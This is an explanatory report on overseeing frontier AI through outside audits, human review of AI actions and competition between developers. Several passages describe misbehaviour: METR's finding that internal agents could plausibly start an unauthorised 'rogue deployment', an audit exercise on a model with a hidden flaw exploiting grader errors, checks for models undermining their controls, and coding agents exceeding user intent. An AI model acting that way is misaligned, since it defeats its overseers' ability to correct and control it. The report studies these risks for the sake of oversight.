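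Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, and all of them knew that the model had a hidden flaw. The teams could also search the training data, which contained documents about the grader's errors. A flaw that arises by accident may leave no such evidence. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about first-level audits, because the team that failed had roughly the access that most outside testers get.

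The closest thing to an audit of several frontier developers is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and information about how the companies used and monitored AI internally. METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it very hard to shut down.

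METR acknowledged limits to this exercise. Any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out, and companies could redact their own information. METR left out some unflattering claims that weren't solidly defensible or very relevant. It also looked at only one kind of risk, while a full audit would also cover misuse, theft and the company's decision-making.

No frontier developer appears to have completed a full audit by early December 2026. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes plans for pilot audits that would take the field "from 0 to 1". AVERI, the institute he founded, aims to encourage auditing more than to do it. OpenAI has gone furthest in giving evaluators internal access, under a programme it announced on November 16, but that work is still under way.

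### Whether audits change behaviour

The strongest evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants had to hire and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept hiring its own auditors. For the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

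Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut their pollution modestly, by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest threat of penalties from the regulator.

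The trial is a serious warning for AI, where developers would normally choose and pay their auditors. But it changed several things at once, so it can't show whether random assignment, independent pay or repeated measurements mattered most. The effect is also unlikely to be the same size in AI. A second engineer can repeat a smokestack reading and compare it with a legal limit, but two honest auditors could disagree about whether an AI company takes warnings from its staff seriously. There is also little scope to assign auditors at random, because there are only a handful of developers and not many more auditors.

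Bad publicity can also check a developer, even when auditors have no inside access. In 2018 Buolamwini and Gebru tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph, and published the results with the companies' names. Raji and Buolamwini (2019, *Actionable Auditing*) retested the three on the same 1,270 photographs of politicians and added two companies that the first study had not named.

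| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released new versions within seven months. Amazon and Kairos had no earlier score, so they may have improved as well. Five companies are also a very small sample, and the named companies could have tuned their programs to photographs like those in the test. Still, this kind of audit looks like a good model for addressing faults that anyone can measure from outside and that embarrass a company. It is less promising for AI used internally, because outsiders have nothing to test.

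Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites for the results. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for job applicants.

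That is under 5% of employers, but the rest didn't necessarily break the law. Employers decide for themselves whether their tool plays a big enough part in hiring for the law to apply, and outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that ignored the law. The city's enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. Compliance with an AI audit law would be just as hard to check if developers could decide whether it applied to them.

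The evidence on frontier AI is less rigorous and fairly discouraging. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, collected 1,120 findings from 449 outside evaluations and judged that 179 pointed to significant risks. For 154 of those 179, or 86%, it found no public record of a specific and proportionate response by the company, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model. Of 211 findings it tracked for effects on policy, 40 had some influence, but only one led to binding action.

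Companies may have fixed more than this suggests, because the researchers counted a response only if the company documented it and credited the finding. The public currently can't tell a developer that quietly repairs a flaw from one that does nothing, which is a good reason for the follow-up step in an audit.

### Laws and voluntary promises

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring audits. SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The advocacy group Transparency Coalition, in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, compares the future auditors, who would verify safety procedures and legal compliance, to financial accounting firms. California's SB 53, in force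 since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators but doesn't require them to use any.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to have independent outside evaluators test their most capable models for severe risks. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds no one qualified. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) notes that some people read the Act and the code as implying a need for independent auditors, although the code mostly discusses tests of models. The code is voluntary, but under the Act's timetable the European Commission gained the power in August 2026 to fine developers who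 break the Act.

The US federal government relies on agreements with developers. CAISI tests models under such agreements and has concentrated on national security since 2025. In September 2026, six companies signed an accord with the White House that originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 and plan to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January 2027.

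Oddly, the auditors will be in place before the standards they might check. The pledges are still voluntary, and the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

### Payment, secrecy and access

The Gujarat result makes payment an obvious worry. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR avoids the simplest version of this problem by taking no money for its evaluations, though it does accept access to models and free use of them. Of the 15 evaluation reports METR lists there, 12 involved a partnership with the developer. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen that anyone can download. An evaluator in this position has to stay on good terms with the companies even if they never pay it. METR has acknowledged that the need for good relationships affected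 its four-company report, including how hard it pushed back on redactions.

Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, describes a different distortion, in which press and social media attention to alarming findings about new models' capabilities pushes evaluators towards dramatic tests. He proposes that evaluation companies sell a technical service and let governments and civil society decide which tests to order. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the developer to pay at their third level. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees company auditors in the United States. Both ideas resemble the Gujarat reforms, but they need funding from someone other than the developer.

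Confidentiality agreements can stop auditors from reporting what they find. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol needed OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI could legally block conclusions that depended on secret information. The review did not change METR's conclusions, but METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), Reuters found that OpenAI and Anthropic had both tried to control what independent auditors published. Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts that protect confidential information.

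The companies have a point, since a report on a jailbreak could teach people to use it. METR also thinks it reasonable for developers to check reports for secrets. But a company that can remove secrets from a report can often remove embarrassing findings too. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had accepted less control in METR's assessment of four companies, none of which had a right to approve the industry-level publication.

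Researchers without such contracts have fewer options. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report jailbreaks. To report jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, researchers had to be accepted into a reward programme and sign an agreement that could silence them indefinitely, even after the company fixed the problem. It wasn't clear whether they could warn a second company whose model had the same weakness. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

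Anthropic's newer programme for hacking-related jailbreaks is more open. Anyone can submit a finding without a confidentiality agreement, publish it once the timing is agreed, and tell other affected developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want similar rules for other dangers. They also want an independent clearing house, like the one software security has had since 1988, to receive reports, grade them and alert every affected company.

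OpenAI's new programme shows how hard it is to settle outside evaluators' access in advance. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups that will work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The programme has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but argues that the programme falls short of Sam Altman's September promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

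Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months examining training, evaluations and internal use to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo complained that OpenAI had narrowed the work. Apollo's head of research wrote that OpenAI took the scope to be "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers from another group, Nightingale, warn that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

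Outsiders can't yet tell who is right, but the dispute shows why Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work in public. Under the terms of METR's earlier pilot, a company that disliked the scope could have left without anyone hearing about it.

### Leaks, scarce auditors and missing standards

Developers reasonably object that giving auditors full access creates more ways for thieves to get in. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which Google supported, lists seven kinds of risk, including theft of the model, stolen passwords and access that nobody remembers to switch off. The danger is real, since outsiders had already reached Claude Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors.

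Hurel and colleagues recommend matching precautions to the type of access, for instance by setting an end date and giving evaluators only the data they need. Auditors can also work on company premises or on monitored computers. A more ambitious approach uses software that lets an auditor test a model without seeing its parameters and without the company seeing the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. Secure access is slower and costs more, but that isn't a good reason to refuse access to meeting notes or approval records, which would be of little use to someone trying to copy a model.

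There are also few people to do the work. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum noted that few organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and different developers often use the same ones. The UK AI Security Institute, one of the largest evaluators, assessed 30 models in two years. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a target of $13 million, enough for 14 staff. Some of the money came from employees of leading AI companies. If six developers all want an auditor by the end of December, they will compete for very few auditors, and some may settle for auditing firms that know little about AI. The Illinois requirement doesn't start until 2028, which leaves a little over a year to train more auditors if someone funds the training.

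Auditing standards are still unsettled. Evaluators design their tests differently, which makes results hard to compare. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a common form for reporting how an evaluation took place, but a reporting form can't settle what counts as a safe company. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, adds that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Waiting for perfect standards would mean no audits for years. Auditors can already check factual claims, such as whether a company ran the tests it said it ran, and leave disputed questions about acceptable risk to regulators.

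A more basic objection is that outside checks can help companies avoid responsibility. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluators shift the burden of proof. If experts can't agree on how to make advanced AI safe, a company that wants to build it should have to show that it can do so safely. Evaluators instead look for evidence of danger, and when they find none, the company continues building it.

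This is a strong argument against relying on tests of finished models, because a test that finds nothing proves little. It applies less to audits of a company's own safety case. In May, METR assessed whether Anthropic's argument showed that the risk was low and concluded that it didn't, but nothing happened to the model as a result. The burden of proof stays with the company only if a law or a customer will stop it when it fails to make its case.

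### The price of an audit

The audit fees that Brundage and colleagues estimate are small for a company that trains frontier models but could seriously burden a start-up. Staff and calendar time may matter more. Apollo's plan for OpenAI requires 24 person-months from Apollo alone. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review OpenAI's alignment evaluations. The assessment window for METR's four-company report lasted a month, and the report came out about two months after the window closed. METR also thanked employees at each company for their substantial effort.

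The largest cost of an external audit comes from delaying a release. In the hypothetical example of the best delay, each month cost $100 million. At that rate, delaying a model for a three-week audit would cost about $70 million, more than 100 times the highest fee estimated for the first level. METR avoided this cost by designing its assessment to be repeated periodically, regardless of what companies were releasing at the time. However, a company can train a more dangerous model and use it internally between audits.

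## Human review of AI decisions and actions

A human reviewer can stop a single bad decision before it does damage, while an auditor might examine a company once or twice a year. Review works only if the reviewer notices the mistake. In experiments, people miss many of a machine's errors and sometimes replace its correct answers with wrong ones.

### Four kinds of oversight and what reviewers need

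In the strictest arrangement, a person must approve every action. This gives the reviewer a chance to stop any error, but the system can't work faster than the reviewer.

A supervisor can instead watch the system and step in when something goes wrong, as a driver does in a car that steers itself. The system then runs at full speed, but the supervisor has to spot the problem in time. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), gives the example of a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky.

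Companies can also review a sample of decisions, for instance 5%, often after the decisions have taken effect. This prevents few errors directly, but it shows how often the system fails and whether it needs closer supervision. Alternatively, a person can review only the cases that the system, or a separate program, flags as doubtful. This saves a lot of time, but nobody reviews the errors that aren't flagged. The EDPS warns that automated systems often can't detect the limits of their abilities, so they may not flag the cases that most need review.

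In all four arrangements, reviewers need enough time, the information behind the decision, the skill to judge it and the authority to refuse. They also need to know that refusing won't get them into trouble. A reviewer has to explain the delay after stopping a correct decision, but can blame the machine after approving a wrong one. The EDPS notes that people may go along with a system because they fear the consequences of overruling it if it later turns out to be right.

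Expert reviewers are of little use if they have no authority to change the system. In 2020 the British exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change the algorithm.

### When review adds errors

Suppose a system gets a share e of its decisions wrong. A reviewer corrects a share d of those errors but also wrongly overturns a share w of the correct decisions. The final error rate is:

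e(1 − d) + (1 − e)w

If an AI system makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions, a reviewer who corrects 60% of its errors and wrongly changes 2% of its correct decisions will fix 30 errors and introduce 19. That leaves 39 errors, which lowers the error rate from 5% to 3.9%. If the system makes only 20 errors, the same reviewer will fix 12 but introduce almost 20, which raises the error rate from 2% to about 2.8%.

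Review reduces the number of errors only if the system's own error rate is above a break-even point:

e = w/(d + w)

For this reviewer, the break-even point is about 3.2%. For a tired reviewer who catches only 20% of errors, it is 9.1%.

| System's error rate | After review, if d = 60% and w = 2% | After review, if d = 20% and w = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.6% | 17.6% |
| 10% | 5.8% | 9.8% |
| 5% | 3.9% | 5.9% |
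| 2% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| 0.5% | 2.2% | 2.4% |

A reviewer who improved the results of last year's system may therefore make this year's more accurate system worse.

Some errors often do more harm than others, but the formula weighs them all equally. Blocking a harmless command wastes a minute of someone's time, while deleting a customer database may put a company out of business. When a missed error does 100 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked action, the reviewer with a d of 60% prevents more harm than they cause if the system makes at least about one error in 3,000 actions.

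That calculation leaves out reviewers' wages, and careful review takes many people. If a system takes 1,000 actions an hour and each needs 30 seconds of review, that is 500 minutes of work every hour, which would take more than eight reviewers working without breaks. With fewer reviewers, either the system has to wait for review or each action gets less attention, which lowers d.

### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

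The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so most of them resemble human review.

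People did 0.64 standard deviations better with AI than without it, but overall the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better at the task than the AI, but did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone where the AI was better.

Two of the tasks show the difference clearly because the AI was right 73% of the time in both. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with AI. They introduced more errors than they corrected, so the error rate rose from 27% for the AI alone to 31%. When identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with AI. The error rate fell from 27% to 10%, so they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors.

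Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust AI on it. That seems likely, and it is a problem for human review as a long-term safeguard, because AI has become much better since these experiments and there are now fewer tasks where the reviewer is better than the AI.

They also found that showing people the AI's level of confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average. Both are popular ways to help reviewers, and the EDPS recommends them.

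Automation bias can affect even experts. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists were significantly less accurate, whatever their level of experience.

In an experiment with 292 students at ETH, a technical university, participants were less likely to adjust advice with a large error than advice with a small one. *Putting a Human in the Loop*, by the researchers Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova on Oxford Law Blogs, explains that the students predicted how well other people had done in a maths test. They could take advice from a statistical model or from other people, and the two sources gave almost identical estimates. When the students had to accept the advice as it was, they chose the model 66% of the time. Letting them adjust it raised this share by 7 percentage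 points and made them more confident, but their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate. When they did adjust the advice, they also tended to change it by less if the error was large.

The students had only short profiles, so they may have had no way to tell a large error from a small one. A loan officer who can phone the applicant is better able to judge. But the experiment is still a good reason to consider that supervising a system may make people more willing to accept it even when their supervision doesn't make it safer.

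#### Reviewers and biased advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether human review prevents discrimination. The researchers recruited 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if a chosen applicant did well at a task or repaid more money. One group had no AI, another got recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third got them from a "generic" system that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants which kind of system they had, and warned those with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

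The warning did not change how much people relied on the advice. They were as likely to follow the generic system, which was discriminatory, as the fair one. Without AI, they favoured women. With the fair system they no longer did, and with the generic system they discriminated against women.

Participants didn't follow either system very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following its recommendations. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Participants overruled a lot of useful advice but still passed on some of the discrimination.

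Follow-up interviews with 13 participants help explain this. They saw their role as representing their employer and didn't want to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer rules on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

In hiring research at the University of Washington, participants followed AI advice much more often than in the European experiment. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, they picked three of five candidates to interview, first without advice and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased suggestions from a simulated AI. TechRepublic reported the main result in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so participants had little reason to disagree with the AI. In the European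 experiment, the applicants differed in education, income and interview scores, and participants wrote down their own preferences before they saw any advice. Either difference might explain the gap.

#### Where people and AI do better together

The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses that people and AI models made for over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that included both were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI systems. People and AI made different kinds of errors, which tended to cancel out.

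The researchers pooled separate diagnoses, which isn't strictly human review because nobody had to decide whether to overrule a machine. A radiologist who starts from the AI's suggestion may repeat its error, in which case pooling their diagnoses wouldn't cancel it out. Similarly, people did well with the bird photographs because they could recognise many birds without help.

### Approving what an AI agent does

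An AI agent that writes software may ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked by default before it ran commands or changed files. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the rate had reached 97% by August.

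Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To test whether people read the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them programming work in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command that would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

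An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers caught only six that the automated check missed, so requiring both to approve each command would raise the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, and every command would have to wait for a person.

Anthropic used these results to promote the automated check, called auto mode, which it then made the default on several plans. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may not have cared much about damage, but they knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. The result probably reflects how someone clicks through requests late in a long session, and underestimates how well an engineer would guard a system that customers depend on.

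Evidence from real use is consistent with the experiment but weaker. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, people choose their own mode and may use different modes for different kinds of work.

About 62% of users had at some point turned off approval requests altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks off. Requiring too many approvals can therefore protect a company less than requiring a few.

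The same users are much more critical when Claude shows them a plan before starting work, rejecting 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. Some of the plan rejections must be about taste rather than safety. Still, users see a plan once, in ordinary language, when they are thinking about what they want, whereas a command comes up in the middle of something else and may be hard to read.

In the error formula, the testers' d was 13.6%. If every request that users normally refuse were harmless, w would be 3%. Approval would then reduce the number of errors only for an agent that gets more than 18% of its actions wrong, and nobody would keep using an agent that bad. Approval can still be worthwhile where one missed error would be a disaster, and Anthropic continues to recommend that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

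Approving requests also takes time. At businesses that adopted auto mode, people who used it completed about 25% more code changes than those who didn't. Some of that gap may be because keener programmers switched first.

### Code that arrives faster than people can read it

Software companies have a second chance to catch an agent's mistakes. Before a change joins the shared code, a programmer normally submits it as a "pull request", and a colleague reads it and either approves it or asks for corrections. Code review is one of the few kinds of human review with detailed records from before and after the arrival of AI.

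*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer ordered staff in June 2025 to double output with AI. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target after ten months, when the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. By then AI had written about 90% of them.

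| | Before the order | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that got an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests that a person approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

The number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. People reviewed over twice as many pull requests as before, but the typical reviewer still commented on about three a month. Almost all of the extra reviews were approvals without comment, which suggests that reviewers had a fixed amount of careful attention to give.

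It isn't clear that the code got worse. The share of changes the company later reversed stayed flat, and so did the number of follow-up repairs. The automated reviews may have made up for the missing human ones, or human review may never have caught many serious errors. Some flaws, such as security holes, can also go unnoticed for years. The study covered one company that was unusually keen on AI, and He and colleagues call their measures of quality coarse.

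Reviewing AI-written code may also take more work per change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. It also cites research showing that many AI-written pull requests get no review.

Developers are turning to AI for help with this workload. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% had used it to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% to decide which changes deserved their attention. The survey found no sign that this solves the problem of volume, but the developers who used AI for review may have been the ones who already had the most to review.

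A backlog of reviews also reduces what companies gain from AI. Researchers who studied more than 100,000 developers told MIT Sloan that large gains in coding didn't lead to equally large gains in finished software because human processes hadn't changed. If those processes catch serious errors, some of that lost speed is necessary for safety.

### The strike on a school in Minab

Reviewers of military targets face much higher stakes. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school and its grounds in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children.

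*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review said that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed to the strike. A French account of the Bloomberg report, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, identifies the AI system as Maven, made by the software company Palantir. Both headlines blame AI for the strike, which goes further than the reported findings.

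Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault in the strike. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

Human review protects people only if the reviewer has time and accurate information. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. This rate doesn't show how long people reviewed each target, because many can work at once and may have started long before the war. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. The public doesn't know who checked the school, how long they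 spent on it, what Maven showed them or which of the reported failures mattered most.

If the satellite images were too old to show a school, a careful reviewer with only those images might also have approved the strike. More time would have helped only if the reviewer had used it to look for newer information.

US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the region, has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. An automated check with access to newer data could catch an outdated record. The military had not officially acknowledged responsibility for the strike when it made these changes.

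### What European law will require

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This category includes many systems used in hiring, lending and policing. The safeguards must suit the level of risk, and either the developer or the organisation using the system can put them in place.

The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, monitor it for problems and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its output, stop the system safely (for instance with a stop button) and remain aware of automation bias.

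These duties cover information, skill and some of the authority a reviewer needs. But Article 14 sets no limit on a reviewer's workload and no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. The duty about awareness looks especially weak because, in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, an explicit warning about discrimination didn't reduce people's reliance on the system. A company could claim to meet the requirements by showing reviewers a training video and giving them a stop button, even if it assigned them 1,000 cases an hour.

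Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Suppose each checker independently catches 60% of false matches (d) and wrongly rejects 2% of correct ones (w). Together they would stop 84% of false matches but also reject about 4% of correct ones. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, the total error rate would be 4.6%, which is worse than with one checker. But the share of cases in which someone acts on a false match would fall from 2% to 0.8%. If the danger is arresting the wrong person, that reduction justifies doubling the checking work.

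The EU AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that an amendment in 2026 postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses that the Act lists individually, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI inside products that already have their own safety rules.

### Ways to improve review, and what they cost in speed

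#### Selective review

Showing people fewer cases saves the most time. Anthropic tested an early version of auto mode's automated check on 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff's agents, and the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and a person reviews only the actions that such a check blocks. The reviewer would see about 40 harmless actions and eight dangerous ones. At 30 seconds each, this would take 24 minutes, compared with 83 hours for all 10,000. The job would also be easier, because about 17% of the actions reviewed would be dangerous, instead of 0.1%. The break-even point in the earlier example was 3.2%.

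However, about two dangerous actions go ahead without anyone seeing them. A random sample of 100 of the remaining actions would take another 50 minutes to review and have only about a 2% chance of including one. Anthropic warned that the check was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems. Auto mode actually takes up even less of people's time than this example suggests, because a blocked agent first looks for a safer way to do the job, and Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

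#### Planted errors

A company can directly estimate d, the share of errors its reviewers catch, by planting known errors in the work they review and counting how many they find. Approval rates can't provide this estimate. Anthropic planted a dangerous command in this way, but only to measure the testers. Each tester saw just one, so the study can't show whether planting errors regularly would keep people alert.

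Planting errors among the AI's actions might help reviewers catch real ones, because reviewers who expect to find something have a reason to keep looking. They might also learn to recognise the planted errors and miss the real ones. One planted error for every 50 real actions would add only ten minutes of work an hour for a team reviewing 1,000 actions. The company also has to make sure that a planted error never takes effect if a reviewer approves it.

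#### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

A radiologist could read a mammogram and record a conclusion before seeing the AI's suggestion. The AI then can't influence the first judgment, and a disagreement between the two is a useful sign that someone should look again. The medical study of pooled diagnoses supports this approach, because its gains came from people and AI making different mistakes. But judging first won't help a reviewer who is much worse at the task than the AI, such as someone who can't recognise a fake hotel review.

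Having reviewers decide each case themselves before seeing the AI's answer is by far the most expensive remedy, because they have to do the whole job. If a decision takes five minutes to make and 30 seconds to check, a team reviewing 1,000 cases an hour would grow from nine people to 84. A hospital may accept that cost for cancer screening, where a doctor would have read the image anyway. Reviewing an agent's individual commands this way makes no sense, but a programmer could write down which files and systems a task should involve before reading the agent's plan.

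#### Protected practice

Reviewers can lose the skill they need to check AI's work. He and colleagues cite research suggesting that long reliance on AI erodes programmers' abilities, and that the people able to check its output are mostly experienced developers. Those developers learned by writing code themselves, which their younger colleagues now do much less. The loss could stay hidden for a long time, because a reviewer who approves everything looks competent as long as the system is usually right.

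Employers can set aside time for people to work without AI. If AI doubles a programmer's output, working one half-day a week without it reduces that week's output by about 5%. This loss may be hard to defend to a manager who has just ordered output to double, especially since the benefit appears only when the AI makes a mistake that an unpractised reviewer would have missed.

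## How competition weakens all four strategies

A developer that adopts any of the four strategies risks losing customers to less careful rivals. A company can get ahead by releasing a model early, skipping a round of tests, keeping auditors out or letting AI agents work without human approval.

### A payoff table for two developers

Suppose two developers are about to release similar models and are competing for $1 billion of business. Each can either test for three more months or rush. If they make the same choice, they split the business equally. If only one rushes, it gets $800 million and the other gets $200 million.

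Every rushed release also risks a serious accident, which would scare off customers and bring new restrictions for the whole industry. On average, each rushed release costs each developer $200 million, whichever of them rushed. The table shows what each developer ends up with, in millions of dollars.

| | B takes care | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | A: 500, B: 500 | A: 0, B: 600 |
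| **A rushes** | A: 600, B: 0 | A: 100, B: 100 |

If company B takes care, company A gets $600 million by rushing and $500 million by taking care. If B rushes, A gets $100 million by rushing and nothing by taking care. Rushing therefore earns A an extra $100 million whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both rush and get $100 million each, when they could have had $500 million each by taking care. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table leaves out harm to everyone else, so the result is even worse for society than for the two companies.

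In this example, a developer that rushes gains $300 million of business but expects to lose $200 million from damage. Developers will take care if something raises the expected loss above the gain.

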